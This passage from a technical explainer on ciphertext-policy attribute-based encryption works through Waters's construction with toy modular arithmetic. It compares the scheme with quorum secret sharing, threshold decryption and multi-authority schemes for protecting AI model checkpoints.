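e(g, g)^(αs) · e(g, g)^(ats) / e(g, g)^(ats) = e(g, g)^(αs).

This is the mask, and C / e(g, g)^(αs) = m. Written as one equation, with ∏ for the product over the rows that she uses, the calculation is

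m = C · ∏ (e(Cᵢ, L) · e(Dᵢ, Kₓ))^(ωᵢ) / e(C′, K).

The toy numbers make this easier to follow. Keep p = 17, s = 5 and the shares 14, 8 and 8, and let a = 1 and α = 11. The exponent of the mask is αs = 55, which leaves 4. Cass's key has t = 4. Following only the exponents of e(g, g), she gets:

- 5·(11 + 4) = 75, which leaves 7, from pairing C′ with K
- 4·14 = 56, which leaves 5, from the weights-engineer row
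- 4·8 = 32, which leaves 15, from the clearance-high row

The two rows add up to 5 + 15 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 3. This matches t times the secret, 4 × 5 = 20, as it should. She subtracts the 3 from 7 and gets 4, the exponent of the mask.

A user who lacks an attribute cannot complete the computation for its row. Ada can pair C₂, from the clearance-high row, with her own L, but the result still contains the factor e(hₓ, g)^(−u₂t), which she cannot cancel without a Kₓ for clearance-high.

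Each row has its own exponent uᵢ so that an attribute can appear more than once in a policy. If two rows for the same attribute had the same uᵢ, anyone could divide one Cᵢ by the other to cancel the hₓ factors, leaving the difference between the two shares hidden in an exponent. A key holder could use that result without having the attribute.

### Why pooled keys fail

Between them, Ada and Ben have Cass's two attributes, one each. They could recover the secret from the plain shares, 14 and 8, but each holder sees only shares multiplied by that holder's own t (and by a, which is 1 here).

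Let Ada's key have t = 3 and Ben's t = 7, with all arithmetic modulo 17. Ada gets 3·14 = 42, which reduces to 8, from the weights-engineer row. Ben gets 7·8 = 56, which reduces to 5, from the clearance-high row. Together these make 13. To remove the unwanted factor, they need 3·5 = 15 for a pairing with Ada's K, or 7·5 = 35, which reduces to 1, for a pairing with Ben's K, so 13 works for neither.

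If Ada and Ben go ahead anyway, they get the wrong mask. The correct exponent is 4. Working modulo 17, pairing C′ with Ada's K gives 5·(11 + 3) = 70 ≡ 2, and subtracting 13 gives 6. Pairing C′ with Ben's K gives 5, and subtracting 13 gives 9.

Ada and Ben could correct the sum if they knew their two exponents. Multiplying Ben's 5 by 3/7 would turn it into a share with Ada's t. Modulo 17, the inverse of 7 is 5, so 3/7 is 3·5 = 15, and Ben's share becomes 15·5 = 75, which reduces to 7. Adding Ada's 8 gives 15, the value needed with Ada's K. In a real group, however, each of them has only g^t and cannot recover t from it, so they cannot rescale their shares.

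Swapping parts of keys does not help either. If Ben sent Ada his Kₓ for clearance-high, which is hₓ^7, she would use it with her own L, which is g^3. The hₓ factors would then have the exponents −3u₂ and 7u₂, so they would not cancel and would leave e(hₓ, g)^(4u₂).

Ada can change her own t, but only by adding a number she knows. To add d, she multiplies K by (g^a)^d, L by g^d and each Kₓ by hₓ^d, all of which she can compute from the public key. This gives her a valid key with exponent t + d. In Waters's version of delegation, a holder drops some of the Kₓ and shifts the rest of the key in this way by a random d. But to match Ben's key, Ada would have to add 7 − 3 = 4, and in a real group she cannot find the difference between two hidden exponents.

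Holders must not learn even their own t. If Cass knew hers, she could compute (g^a)^t from the public key and divide K by it, which would leave g^α, the master secret key, and let her open every header in the system. The key authority therefore has to delete each t as soon as it has made the key, including any copy in its logs.

When Cass joins the security team, the authority cannot send her just one more Kₓ, because it would need the t from her old key to make one that works with that key. Instead, it issues a whole new key with a new t, and her old key still works.

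Bethencourt and colleagues had already used a random exponent to bind the parts of each key together, and Waters describes his construction as similar in structure and intuition. His paper's main advance is the security proof, which is necessary because cleverer attacks could succeed even though these fail.

### Sizes and operation counts

Group elements and pairings are the natural units for comparing schemes. In the table, U is the number of attributes in the system, A the number in one key, ℓ the number of rows in the policy and k the number of rows a reader uses. The last column is for a system with only the three attributes in the example policy.

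| | 2011 construction | 2007 scheme | 2011 construction, Cass and the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in the public key | U + 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Elements in an attribute key | A + 2 | 2A + 1 | 4 |
| Elements in the header | 2ℓ + 2 | 2ℓ + 2 | 8 |
| Pairings to encrypt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairings to decrypt | 2k + 1 | 2k + 1 | 5 |

Encryption needs no pairings because e(g, g)^α is already in the public key. In the 2011 construction, the owner computes three powers for each row and two more for the header, so the example policy requires eleven. On commonly used curves, eight group elements take around a kilobyte, so even a policy with a hundred rows adds almost nothing to the size of a terabyte checkpoint.

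The work of decrypting depends on how many rows a reader uses, not on the length of the policy. If the owner adds fifty more ways to qualify, joined by ORs, the header grows but Cass still needs two rows. When a reader qualifies in several ways, the software should pick the one that uses the fewest rows. Bethencourt and colleagues make a single pass through the access tree to find the smallest set of attributes that satisfies it.

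Readers can also merge pairings. Every e(Cᵢ, L) has the same L, so Cass can raise each Cᵢ to its recombination weight, multiply the results together, and compute a single pairing with L. That reduces the total from 2k + 1 pairings to k + 2, or from five to four for the checkpoint. This is consistent with Hohenberger and Waters' *Attribute-Based Encryption with Fast Decryption*, which states that many practical schemes require one pairing for each attribute used.

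Waters gives an even more efficient variant, but it has a restriction. It uses s in place of every uᵢ. C′ = g^s then replaces all the Dᵢ, which shrinks the header to ℓ + 2 elements. All the pairings with Kₓ now share the input C′ and can merge too, so Cass can decrypt with two pairings, however many rows she uses.

Each attribute may appear in only one row, because sharing one exponent brings back the problem of dividing one row by another. Waters avoids this limit by numbering the copies of an attribute, as in "Professor:1" and "Professor:2". Every key must then contain all the copies, up to a maximum that the authority chooses in advance. This restriction would not be a problem for the example policy, which mentions each attribute once.

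The public key of the main construction has an element hₓ for every attribute, so the authority must list the attributes when it runs Setup. That would be inconvenient for an AI developer that often starts new projects. In another variant, Waters replaces hₓ with H(x), where H is a hash function that turns any text into a group element. This shrinks the public key to three elements, and an owner can use a new project's name in a policy without changing the public key. The 2007 scheme hashes its attributes in the same way. The hashed version is more practical here, although its proof has to treat H as a perfectly random function.

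Early attempts at CP-ABE with a stronger proof than the 2007 scheme's had far more overhead. Waters compares his construction with one that Goyal, Jain, Pandey and Sahai published in 2008, which fits every policy into one large, fixed tree. For a system with 100 attributes and a policy of 20 nodes, he estimates that the 2008 scheme's ciphertexts have about 140,000 times the overhead of the 2007 scheme's. His main construction brings the overhead back to that of the 2007 scheme. He also offers a version that rests on a more standard assumption, but its header grows with the number of rows multiplied by the largest number of columns allowed.

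Later pairing schemes made decryption faster. Riepel and Wee (2022), in *FABEO*, compare several by whether they support arbitrary attribute names, repeated attributes and fast decryption. The 2007 scheme lacks only fast decryption, while Waters's main construction lacks both fast decryption and arbitrary attribute names. Their scheme, FABEO, supports all three and decrypts with three pairings for any policy.

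### Headers that do not grow with the policy

In all of these pairing schemes, the header has at least one piece for each row of the matrix, so it grows with the number of rows. In *Ciphertext-Policy ABE for NC1 Circuits with Constant-Size Ciphertexts from Succinct LWE*, Liu, Zhang and Fu (2026) present a lattice-based scheme that avoids this growth. They start from a 2021 lattice scheme by Datta and colleagues, which also splits its secret with a policy matrix and puts two vectors in the ciphertext for each row.

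The 2021 scheme stops collusion in much the same way as Waters's. Each key has a fresh random vector, and decryption multiplies the shares by it. The one difference is that the vector always begins with 1, which leaves the secret unscaled and affects only the random numbers that hide it. Those random numbers cancel when all the pieces come from one key.

Liu, Zhang and Fu replace the separate pieces with a commitment, a single small matrix that the owner computes from all the rows. A reader who knows the policy can compute the piece for any row she needs from the commitment and public values. The ciphertext then has three components regardless of the policy's length, and its size depends only on the security level.

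The policy must still accompany the header, because readers need the matrix to decrypt. The authority must also fix a maximum policy size at Setup. The scheme as described encrypts a single bit, so a 256-bit data key would need an extension or many repetitions. A smaller header hardly matters to an owner storing terabyte checkpoints, because the header was already tiny. It matters more for broadcasting to a very large number of users, the application Liu, Zhang and Fu propose, where the policy could otherwise need a row for each recipient.

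## One qualified person or several people together: CP-ABE compared with quorum secret sharing

CP-ABE and quorum secret sharing both use linear secret sharing, but for opposite purposes. Quorum secret sharing gives the shares to different people, who must combine them to recover a key, while CP-ABE assigns the shares to attributes and prevents different people from combining them.

The example policy's toy secret is 5, with a share of 14 for weights-engineer and a share of 8 for clearance-high. If the owner gives the 14 to Ada and the 8 to Ben, they can add the shares to recover the secret together, but neither can do it alone. This is a 2-of-2 quorum. CP-ABE hides the same shares in the header, and the random exponents in Ada's and Ben's keys stop them from combining what they find. Only someone like Cass, who has both attributes in one key, can open the header.

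In CP-ABE, "A AND B" requires one person with both labels, whereas in a quorum it requires two people. If an owner encrypts a file under "weights-engineer AND security-officer", anyone with both labels can open it alone, and if nobody has both, nobody can open it. The policy doesn't let an engineer and a security officer open the file together, which the owner may have intended.

The methods also differ in the work each new file requires. If the owner splits every data key with Shamir's scheme, each member of the quorum needs a new share for every checkpoint. With CP-ABE, the owner also makes new shares for every checkpoint, but they go into the header, and people can use them with the attribute keys they already have.

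### Systems that accept pooled credentials

Some older systems that Waters describes fall between CP-ABE and quorum secret sharing. All holders of a credential share one key pair, as in the layered encryption that Ada and Ben could open together, but here holders of different credentials are allowed to pool their keys. The owner splits a secret according to a formula and encrypts each share under the matching credential's public key. A group can decrypt if its members' combined credentials satisfy the formula.

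For the checkpoint, the owner would encrypt the 14 under the weights-engineer key and the 8 twice, once under the clearance-high key and once under the incident-response key. Any weights engineer and anyone with high clearance could then combine what they have, as in a quorum, and the owner wouldn't need their names, as in CP-ABE.

However, Cass can still decrypt alone. Such a system can't guarantee that two people took part or that any one of them was fully qualified. Bethencourt and colleagues warn that without collusion resistance, an attacker who obtains a few private keys can do devastating damage. At an AI developer, a thief who tricked one junior engineer and one cleared administrator out of their keys would have the same access as Cass.

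### Four access rules

An owner may want any two of three directors to be able to open a checkpoint together. Shamir's 2-of-3 scheme can enforce this rule, but a single CP-ABE header can't. A CP-ABE policy can include a "2 of 3" gate over the attributes "director-1", "director-2" and "director-3", but one key must hold two of those attributes to satisfy it. Each director's key has only one, so the directors can't open the header alone or together. If the authority instead gives all three the attribute "director" and the policy requires it, each of them can open the header alone.

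CP-ABE is much better for a policy like "anyone on the evaluation team, including people who join next year", because new members' keys also open old files. Quorum secret sharing requires giving shares to particular people. Setting t to 1 in effect gives every member a copy of the key, and somebody must still give a copy to each newcomer. With a higher t, adding a newcomer takes more work. Waters and Wu (2026), in the slides for *Silent Threshold Cryptography from Pairings*, note that when a user joins, either a dealer has to deal the shares again or the members have to repeat the protocol they used to create the key jointly.

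A single CP-ABE header cannot enforce a rule that no one reads alone, because anyone whose key satisfies the policy can read without help, and if no key satisfies it, nobody can read. Quorum secret sharing with a threshold t of at least 2 enforces the rule as long as nobody collects two shares and nobody keeps the reconstructed key after using it.

The last rule is that an engineer must be able to read a file offline, perhaps on an isolated cluster or during a network failure. With CP-ABE, she needs only the encrypted file, its header and her own key. A quorum could meet in one room without a network, but she can't read the file without the other members.

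No design can give an engineer offline access to a file and prevent her from decrypting the file alone, because offline access means she already has everything she needs. The owner has to choose between offline access and requiring a second person for each file. Offline access is more useful for datasets and routine checkpoints that many people open every day. Requiring a second person makes more sense for finished weights, which are the most valuable and need to be decrypted less often.

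### Insiders, lost keys and unlimited computing power

The table compares the basic form of each method.

| | CP-ABE | Quorum secret sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be known in advance | Nobody by name; the owner needs only the attributes | The n people who receive shares |
| Interaction needed to decrypt | None | At least t holders take part |
| Chance to refuse or log each use | None once a person has a key and the file | Each holder can refuse and keep a log |
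| Insider risk | One qualified holder can leak the file | It takes t holders to leak the key |
| Lost keys | The key authority issues a replacement | The key is gone if fewer than t shares remain |
| Secrecy against unlimited computing power | No | Yes, against anyone with fewer than t shares |

The difference in insider risk grows with the number of people who qualify. Suppose each holder has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a key in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people satisfy a CP-ABE policy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. In a 2-of-3 quorum, two of the three holders must leak, which has a chance of about 3 in a million.

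These figures make the quorum look safer than it is. Insiders can recruit one another, and a single phishing campaign can catch several people, so leaks are not independent. If 200 engineers need the file for their work, the quorum will also have to approve their requests, and each engineer can then leak what they receive.

A company that uses CP-ABE can still log and refuse downloads from its storage system. This gives it some of the control that a quorum has, but only over copies that people fetch from that system. Someone who decrypts an old backup with a valid attribute key does not appear in the log.

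Requiring more shares makes a quorum more resistant to theft but increases the risk of losing the key. A t-of-n quorum can survive the loss of n − t shares and the theft of t − 1. A 2-of-3 quorum survives one of each, and a 3-of-5 quorum survives two of each. A 4-of-5 quorum would survive three thefts, but losing two shares would make the file permanently unreadable. CP-ABE has no such trade-off among readers, because a lost attribute key affects only its holder. The comparable accident in CP-ABE is losing the master secret key, which would leave existing attribute keys working but prevent the authority from issuing new ones.

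Unlike Shamir's shares, a CP-ABE header is not secure against unlimited computing power. In Waters's construction, an attacker with enough computing power could work out s from g^s and remove the mask without any attribute key. An attacker can therefore copy a header today and wait for a better method of breaking it.

The advantage is limited in practice because Shamir's scheme gives perfect protection only to the data key. The artifact itself is encrypted with an ordinary cipher such as AES-256, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could ignore the shares and try every possible key.

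### Rebuilding a key and threshold decryption

When a quorum rebuilds a key from its shares, the whole key exists on some machine. If that key wraps the data keys of a hundred checkpoints, approval to open one checkpoint exposes all hundred to whoever controls the machine. Threshold decryption avoids this because the members use their shares without bringing them together. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe the process:

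1. A key generation algorithm produces one public key and n secret key shares.
2. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key.
3. Each participating holder applies their key share to the ciphertext and produces a decryption share, which works only for that ciphertext.
4. A combiner collects t decryption shares and computes the message.

ElGamal encryption, a standard public-key scheme, shows why this works. The private key is a number x and the public key is g^x. To encrypt m, the owner picks a random r and publishes g^r and m · g^(xr). A holder with the share f(i) raises g^r to that power. The combiner raises each holder's result to its Shamir recombination weight and multiplies them together to get g^(xr), then divides m · g^(xr) by this value to recover m.

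In the earlier 2-of-3 example, the secret is x = 5 and persons 1 and 2 have the shares 8 and 11. If r = 4 and exponents are reduced modulo 17, person 1 returns g^(4·8) = g^32 = g^15, and person 2 returns g^(4·11) = g^44 = g^10. The recombination weights are 2 and −1, so the combiner gets g^(2·15 − 10) = g^20 = g^3. This equals g^(xr), because xr = 5·4 = 20, and nobody has revealed a share or computed x.

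If m is the data key for a terabyte checkpoint, it appears on the combiner's machine, which needs it to decrypt the checkpoint. Threshold decryption protects the long-term private key, so each approval releases only one data key. The holders also see every request and can refuse or record it. As long as fewer than t of them are dishonest, at least one honest holder sees every use of the private key.

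A dishonest holder can also corrupt the result. If person 2 returns 9 instead of 10, the combiner gets 21, which reduces to 4, and can't tell who returned the wrong value. Boneh and colleagues describe "robust" schemes, in which each decryption share comes with a proof that anyone can check.

The main concern in Boneh and colleagues' paper is bribery. In common threshold schemes, t members can jointly construct a decryption key and sell it without leaving evidence of who they are. They can also frame another member, because t shares determine all the others. In the toy example, persons 1 and 2 can compute person 3's share as −1·8 + 2·11 = 14 and leak it.

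Boneh and colleagues propose traitor tracing, in which an investigator who obtains the illicit decryption program feeds it test ciphertexts to identify at least one of the people who made it. *Optimal Threshold Traitor Tracing* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents two schemes in which the sizes of all keys and ciphertexts grow only with the logarithm of n. In earlier schemes, some of these grew at least as fast as the cube root of n, unless the scheme relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, which is powerful but impractical. One of the two new schemes rests on a standard assumption about pairings.

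Tracing has limited value for a single set of weights. Boneh and colleagues acknowledge that members can evade it by running an anonymous decryption service instead of selling a program. Even more simply, dishonest members of a weights quorum can decrypt one header and sell the 32-byte data key, which is the same whoever recovers it. Tracing is more useful when a buyer wants to open many future files.

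### Splitting the data key between a policy and a quorum

An owner can combine the two methods. Suppose that only people who satisfy the example policy should open the finished weights, and that two of three directors must also approve. The owner does the following:

1. Generate a random string k1 as long as the data key k.
2. Compute k2 = k XOR k1. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.
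3. Encrypt k1 under the CP-ABE policy.
4. Split k2 with Shamir's 2-of-3 scheme and encrypt each share under one director's public key.
5. Store all the ciphertexts beside the artifact and delete k, k1 and k2.

If the four-bit key k is 1011 and k1 is 0110, then k2 is 1011 XOR 0110 = 1101. XOR undoes itself, so 0110 XOR 1101 recovers the key, 1011. Someone with only one part learns nothing about the key, because every possible k is still equally likely.

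To open the file, Cass decrypts the header to obtain k1, then asks the directors for approval. Two of them decrypt their shares and send them to her, and she recovers k2 and computes k. Neither a thief with Cass's attribute key, who can obtain only k1, nor the three directors together, who can recover only k2, can compute k. An engineer who joins next year can use the same file without any change to it, because the owner had to name only the directors.

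The combination also has weaknesses from both methods. Cass can no longer work offline, and if two directors lose their private keys, the file is lost. Encrypting the directors' shares for storage gives up Shamir's protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The approval covers only the first time Cass opens the file, because she can keep k and use it again. If every use needs approval, decryption must happen on a guarded machine that does not let her copy the key.

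One person may also have both roles. A director who is a weights engineer with high clearance can decrypt k1 and already has one share of k2, so she needs only one other director to open the file. Two people must still take part, but if one director's approval were enough, she could open the file alone.

### Separation of duties with two policies

Separation of duties divides a sensitive task among different roles so that no one person can complete it. An owner could try to enforce it with CP-ABE alone by encrypting k1 under "weights-engineer AND clearance-high" and k2 under "security-officer". Cass can decrypt k1, and Sam, a security officer, can decrypt k2. They can then combine the two, because collusion resistance applies within each header and does not restrict what people do with the strings they decrypt.

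This fails if one person satisfies both policies. Dana, a weights engineer with high clearance who is also a security officer, can open both headers and compute k by herself. The key authority therefore has to refuse to certify anyone for both roles.

When the authority issues a key, it has to check for conflicting attributes across all the keys that the person has received and may still be able to use, not only within the new one. Suppose Cass moves to the security team and receives a new key for {security-officer}. Her old key still has the attributes of a cleared weights engineer. Neither key satisfies both policies, but she can open one header with each. Adding "NOT security-officer" to the engineers' policy doesn't help, because her old key satisfies that too.

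A two-person rule within one role is harder, because if the owner encrypts both parts under "weights-engineer", every engineer can open both. The binary encoding that CP-ABE uses for comparisons can solve this. The authority gives each engineer a different staff number and certifies each binary digit as an attribute. For each digit position, the owner splits k into two new random parts and puts one in a header for engineers with a 0 in that position and the other in a header for engineers with a 1.

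Suppose Cass's number is 01 and her colleague Eve's is 11. Cass can decrypt only the part for 0 at the first digit and Eve only the part for 1, so together they recover k. They both get the same part for the second digit, which doesn't help them. Any two staff numbers differ in at least one digit, so any two engineers can open the file. One engineer alone can't, because she never gets both parts for the same digit.

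Ten digits require twenty headers and cover up to 1,024 engineers, including people the company has not hired yet. Neither a single CP-ABE header nor an ordinary quorum can do this. The rule holds only if nobody ever has keys with two different staff numbers, so a replacement key must keep the old number.

### Attribute-based schemes that let people cooperate

Some variants of CP-ABE let chosen people pool their attributes. *GO-CP-ABE* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2018) places each user in exactly one group. Users can decrypt together only if they belong to the same group and their combined attributes satisfy the policy.

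Waters's construction suggests a way to do this. Collusion fails there because each key has its own exponent t. If the authority gave Ada and Ben the same exponent, say t = 3, their results for the toy header would be 3·14 = 42, which reduces to 8, and 3·8 = 24, which reduces to 7. These add to 15, which is the 3·5 they need. A shared exponent would therefore let members of a group pool their keys with each other but not with outsiders.

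Within a group, this has the same weakness as the older systems that accept pooled credentials. If Ada and Ben are on the same project, together they can open every file the owner meant only for a person with both attributes. It doesn't create a two-person rule either, since Cass can still decrypt alone. Perera, Nakamura and colleagues (2020), who built a lattice-based version, intend it for cases where no single user satisfies the policy. Whether that holds depends on which attributes the authority issues, and a later promotion could give one user enough attributes to satisfy the policy alone.

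Other schemes, such as Xue, Xue and colleagues' *An Attribute-Based Controlled Collaborative Access Control Scheme for Public Cloud Storage* (2019), aim to let the owner decide when users may cooperate. Leung and co-authors' *An Efficient Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption Scheme Supporting Collaborative Decryption With Blockchain* lets a user who lacks an attribute use the keys of others in the same group, but only with the data owner's permission. *Blockchain-Based Ciphertext-Policy Attribute-Based Encryption for Controlled Multi-User Collaboration* marks individual ciphertexts as open to cooperation by binding a special attribute to them. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, then control the exchange between group members. Marking individual files is an improvement for a developer, who could allow pooling for a shared dataset and forbid it for finished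 weights.

*Efficient CP-ABE Scheme With Shared Decryption in Cloud Storage* describes a scheme in which several designated alternates can decrypt data together if the authorised user can't do it in time. An AI developer could use this in emergencies, such as when the only engineer cleared for a checkpoint is unreachable. The engineer could still decrypt the checkpoint alone at other times, and no single alternate would gain access.

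Das and colleagues go further in combining the two methods. To build their tracing schemes, they introduced attribute-based threshold encryption, which includes both threshold encryption and attribute-based encryption as special cases. They suggest it may have uses beyond tracing. Enforcing rules such as "any three cleared engineers" is an obvious candidate.

A separate line of work extends quorums to richer policies. In the scheme from Waters and Wu's 2025 paper, each person creates their own key pair. Anyone can then combine a list of public keys with a Boolean formula that defines which groups may decrypt. No dealer knows the whole secret, and the members don't have to run a joint protocol. A ciphertext consists of four group elements and a short tag. The proof covers static security, in which the attacker must commit to its choices in advance. The scheme needs a set of public values that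 grows with the square of the number of users, so 1,000 users would require on the order of a million values. The growth is much slower for simple "t of n" rules.

*Distributed Monotone Policy Encryption with Stronger Security for DNFs and Threshold Policies* (Goyal and Yadugiri, 2026) offers stronger security for lattice-based schemes of this kind when the policy is a "t of n" rule or an OR of ANDs. Earlier lattice-based schemes were secure only if the attacker fixed both the policy and the corrupted users before setup. *DASTE* (Pradhan and Dutta, 2026) also builds policies from people's registered public keys, and lets the policy change after encryption without anyone decrypting the file. Its lattice version is proven secure against coalitions of bounded size.

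An owner of terabyte files doesn't need most of this machinery. Goyal and Yadugiri point out that the difficult part is compactness, meaning a ciphertext that grows more slowly than the policy. Without that requirement, the owner can split the data key into shares using a policy matrix, label each row with a person, and encrypt each row's share under that person's ordinary public key. The extra ciphertext is small compared with a checkpoint. But every row needs a named person who already has a public key, so the policy still can't include people who will be hired later.

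## Who issues the keys, and what that party can do

In CP-ABE, a key authority vouches for users, so the owner can admit people they could not have named. The authority certifies attributes, for example by deciding that Cass is a weights engineer. It also holds the master secret key, from which it makes everyone's attribute keys. In the basic scheme one party has both powers, but they fail in different ways, and an organisation can separate them.

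### False certificates and a stolen master key

Suppose a bribed clerk records an outsider, Max, as a weights engineer with high clearance. The authority issues him a genuine key for those two attributes, and he can open every file whose policy the attributes satisfy, including old backups. He can't open files meant only for the security team. The authority's records list his key, so an auditor who compares those records with the staff list can find him.

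Theft of the master secret key does much more damage. In Waters's construction, pairing the stolen g^α with a header's C′ gives the mask, so the thief needs no attribute key and the policy makes no difference. This works on every header made under that public key, including those that owners make after the theft but before switching to a new key. Unlike Max, the thief appears in no record of issued keys.

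If the master key is stolen, the company has to run Setup again, issue new attribute keys to everyone and wrap every data key again under the new public key. Even then, a thief who has already copied an old header and its artifact can still open them.

*Registered Attribute-Based Encryption* (Hohenberger, Lu and colleagues, 2023) names this kind of theft and key escrow as common obstacles to deploying attribute-based encryption. Key escrow means that someone other than the holder can produce the holder's decryption key. A company may welcome escrow for its own files, because the authority can replace a lost key or open an engineer's work after she leaves. Escrow is harder to accept when several organisations share a system and one of them runs the authority.

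The authority must also destroy the exponent a after Setup. Anyone who knows a and has one attribute key can compute L^a = g^(at) and use it to extract g^α from K. A holder who learned her own t could also extract g^α. The authority doesn't need a after Setup, because g^a is enough for issuing keys. If it made hₓ by raising g to a known power b, it must destroy b too, since a holder who learned b could compute Kₓ = L^b and give herself the attribute x. The version that hashes attribute names avoids this second danger.

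Lewko and Waters describe a simple way to separate certifying attributes from issuing keys. Each certifying body signs statements such as "this person is a weights engineer". The person takes the signed statements to a central authority, which checks that they all name the same person and then issues one attribute key. Each attribute's name includes the signer's public verification key, so "cleared" signed by the security office is a different attribute from "cleared" signed by anyone else.

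This needs no new cryptography, and a company could use it to let human resources certify jobs and the security office certify clearances. It does not protect against theft of the master secret key, which the central authority still holds. Lewko and Waters add that copying the key to more machines to share the load may make it easier to steal.

### Sharing the master key among servers

A company can split the master key among servers so that no single machine has it. This works well for attribute keys in Waters's construction because α appears in only one component, K = g^α · g^(at), where it is added in the exponent. Each server can therefore contribute to a key separately, as quorum members do in threshold decryption.

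Suppose that three servers have Shamir shares α₁, α₂ and α₃ of α, and that any two of them can issue a key:

1. Cass sends her request to two servers, and each checks her attributes.
2. Each server i picks its own random exponent tᵢ. It returns g^(αᵢ) · g^(a·tᵢ), g^(tᵢ), and hₓ^(tᵢ) for every attribute x that it approves.
3. Cass raises each server's reply to that server's recombination weight and multiplies the matching parts together.

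The result is an ordinary attribute key, whose exponent t is the weighted sum of the servers' exponents. In the toy system, α is 11 and a is 1. Sharing α with the line 11 + 5x modulo 17 gives the servers 16, 4 and 9. Server 1 picks 6, so its part of K has the exponent 16 + 6 = 22, which reduces to 5. Server 2 picks 8, so its part has the exponent 4 + 8 = 12. With the weights 2 and −1, Cass gets t = 2·6 − 8 = 4, and her K has the exponent 2·5 − 12 = −2, or 15 modulo 17. A single authority using t = 4 would have given her K the same exponent, 11 + 4 = 15.

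Neither server learned Cass's t, and g^α never existed on any machine. The servers also certify her attributes independently. If server 2 approves only weights-engineer, Cass receives just one of the two parts of Kₓ for clearance-high and can't use that attribute.

Cass can use public values to check that the finished key satisfies e(K, g) = e(g, g)^α · e(g^a, L) and, for each attribute x, e(Kₓ, g) = e(hₓ, L). These checks would reveal a bad key from a faulty server, though the server could still delay her.

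The servers can create α together. Each picks a random number and deals out Shamir shares of it, and every server adds up the shares it receives. The sum of all the random numbers is α, which nobody has seen. They can make g^a by each publishing g raised to a secret random power and multiplying the results.

Reading a file still needs no quorum, so the servers cannot allow or block access to individual files, as they could if a quorum had to approve each decryption. They act only when somebody joins or changes role, and an hour's delay then does little harm.

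Sharing the key doesn't prevent false certification if all three servers consult the same personnel database, because they will all certify the same impostor. It also helps little if one administrator can log in to every server. Hohenberger and colleagues note that, in any scheme of this kind, other parties still issue the holders' keys, and an attacker who compromises enough of those parties can read everything. Sharing the key is still the easiest remedy for a single AI developer to adopt, because headers, attribute keys and decryption stay the same.

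### Attributes from two organisations

Suppose that an AI lab holds a sensitive dataset, and that only its own employees with a government clearance may read it. The policy is

employee@lab AND cleared@government.

Rouselakis and Waters point out in *Efficient Statically-Secure Large-Universe Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (2015) that if two organisations used a single key authority, one would have to cede control to the other or to a third party. In multi-authority ABE, each organisation issues keys for its own attributes, and a policy can combine those attributes.

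Splitting the data key between two separate CP-ABE systems would not enforce this policy, because collusion resistance doesn't extend across headers. Ada, who works at the lab but has no government clearance, could recover the data key by combining her part with the part held by Gil, a cleared official who doesn't work there.

Chase (2007), in *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption*, explains that if two authorities never communicate and know people only by their attributes, they can't distinguish one person who asks both for keys from two people who each ask a different one. Everyone therefore needs a global identifier that nobody else can claim and every authority can verify. A passport number might work for the lab and the government, but the government would struggle to verify a lab staff number.

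In Chase's scheme, each authority has a secret function that turns a user's identifier into a random-looking number. Suppose the lab's function gives 6 for Cass and the government's gives 3. Each authority builds her key around its number, so with enough attributes from both she can recover 6 and 3 in hidden form. A central authority, which knows both functions, gives her a correction that brings the sum of her numbers to a fixed system secret. If the secret is 11, her correction is 2. Ada and Gil have different numbers, so if they combine one's lab key with the other's government key, neither's correction brings the sum to 11.

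The central authority learns nobody's attributes, but it can decrypt every message. Chase's basic scheme also requires a user to have enough attributes from every authority, and each authority issues keys only once per identifier. If Cass changes jobs, she needs a new identifier and new keys from every authority. Chase and Chow removed the central authority in *Improving Privacy and Security in Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption* (2009), but according to Lewko and Waters, the policy still had to be an AND over a fixed set of authorities.

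### How a shared identity ties keys together

The 2011 scheme of Lewko and Waters allows any formula of ANDs and ORs over attributes from any authorities, and the authorities don't need to know about one another. In Waters's single-authority construction, a random value t binds the parts of a key together. In the multi-authority scheme, no authority sees a person's whole key, so none can choose t. The scheme instead uses a group element H, a hash of the person's identifier that every authority can compute for itself.

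For each of its attributes, an authority picks two secret exponents, α and y, and publishes e(g, g)^α and g^y. The key for one attribute is

K = g^α · H^y.

To encrypt, the owner picks a random s, masks the message with e(g, g)^s and uses the policy matrix twice. The first time, the matrix splits s into shares λ. The second time, it splits the number 0 into shares ω. For each row, the owner picks a random r and publishes

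C₁ = e(g, g)^λ · e(g, g)^(αr), C₂ = g^r, C₃ = g^(yr) · g^ω.

A reader with the attribute for that row computes

C₁ · e(H, C₃) / e(K, C₂) = e(g, g)^λ · e(H, g)^ω.

Pairing K with C₂ produces e(g, g)^(αr) · e(H, g)^(yr), which cancels the factor with α in C₁ and the factor with y from C₃. This leaves the share of s, masked by a share of 0. When the reader combines enough rows, the shares of s add up to s and the shares of 0 add up to 0, which removes the masks. The masks cancel only if every row has the same H.

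Take s = 5 with the shares 14 for the lab's row and 8 for the government's, as for the checkpoint. Let the shares of 0 be 6 and 11, which add up to 17 and so to 0 modulo 17. If Cass's H is g^4, her rows give

14 + 4·6 = 38, which reduces to 4, and 8 + 4·11 = 52, which reduces to 1.

They add up to 5, the secret. If Ada's H is g^3 and Gil's is g^9, she gets 14 + 3·6 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17, and he gets 8 + 9·11 = 107, which is 5. Their sum is 20, or 3 modulo 17, so Ada and Gil don't recover the secret.

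A thief who steals the government's secrets can certify anyone as cleared, but not as an employee. To read the dataset, the thief would also need help from someone like Ada, or the lab's secrets. If the policy joined the two attributes with OR instead, stealing either authority's secrets would be enough to read the dataset. The owner can therefore choose how far to trust each authority by how the policy combines their attributes, which is impossible when one authority certifies everything.

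An authority can open a file if its own attributes satisfy the policy. In *Fully secure multi-authority ciphertext-policy attribute-based encryption without random oracles*, Liu, Cao and colleagues observed that no CP-ABE system completely prevented individual authorities from decrypting files, and proposed another multi-authority scheme.

Mistakes about identity are just as dangerous as mistakes about attributes. If the government issues a "cleared" key under Ada's identifier to someone impersonating her, that person can give the key to Ada, who can combine it with her employee key.

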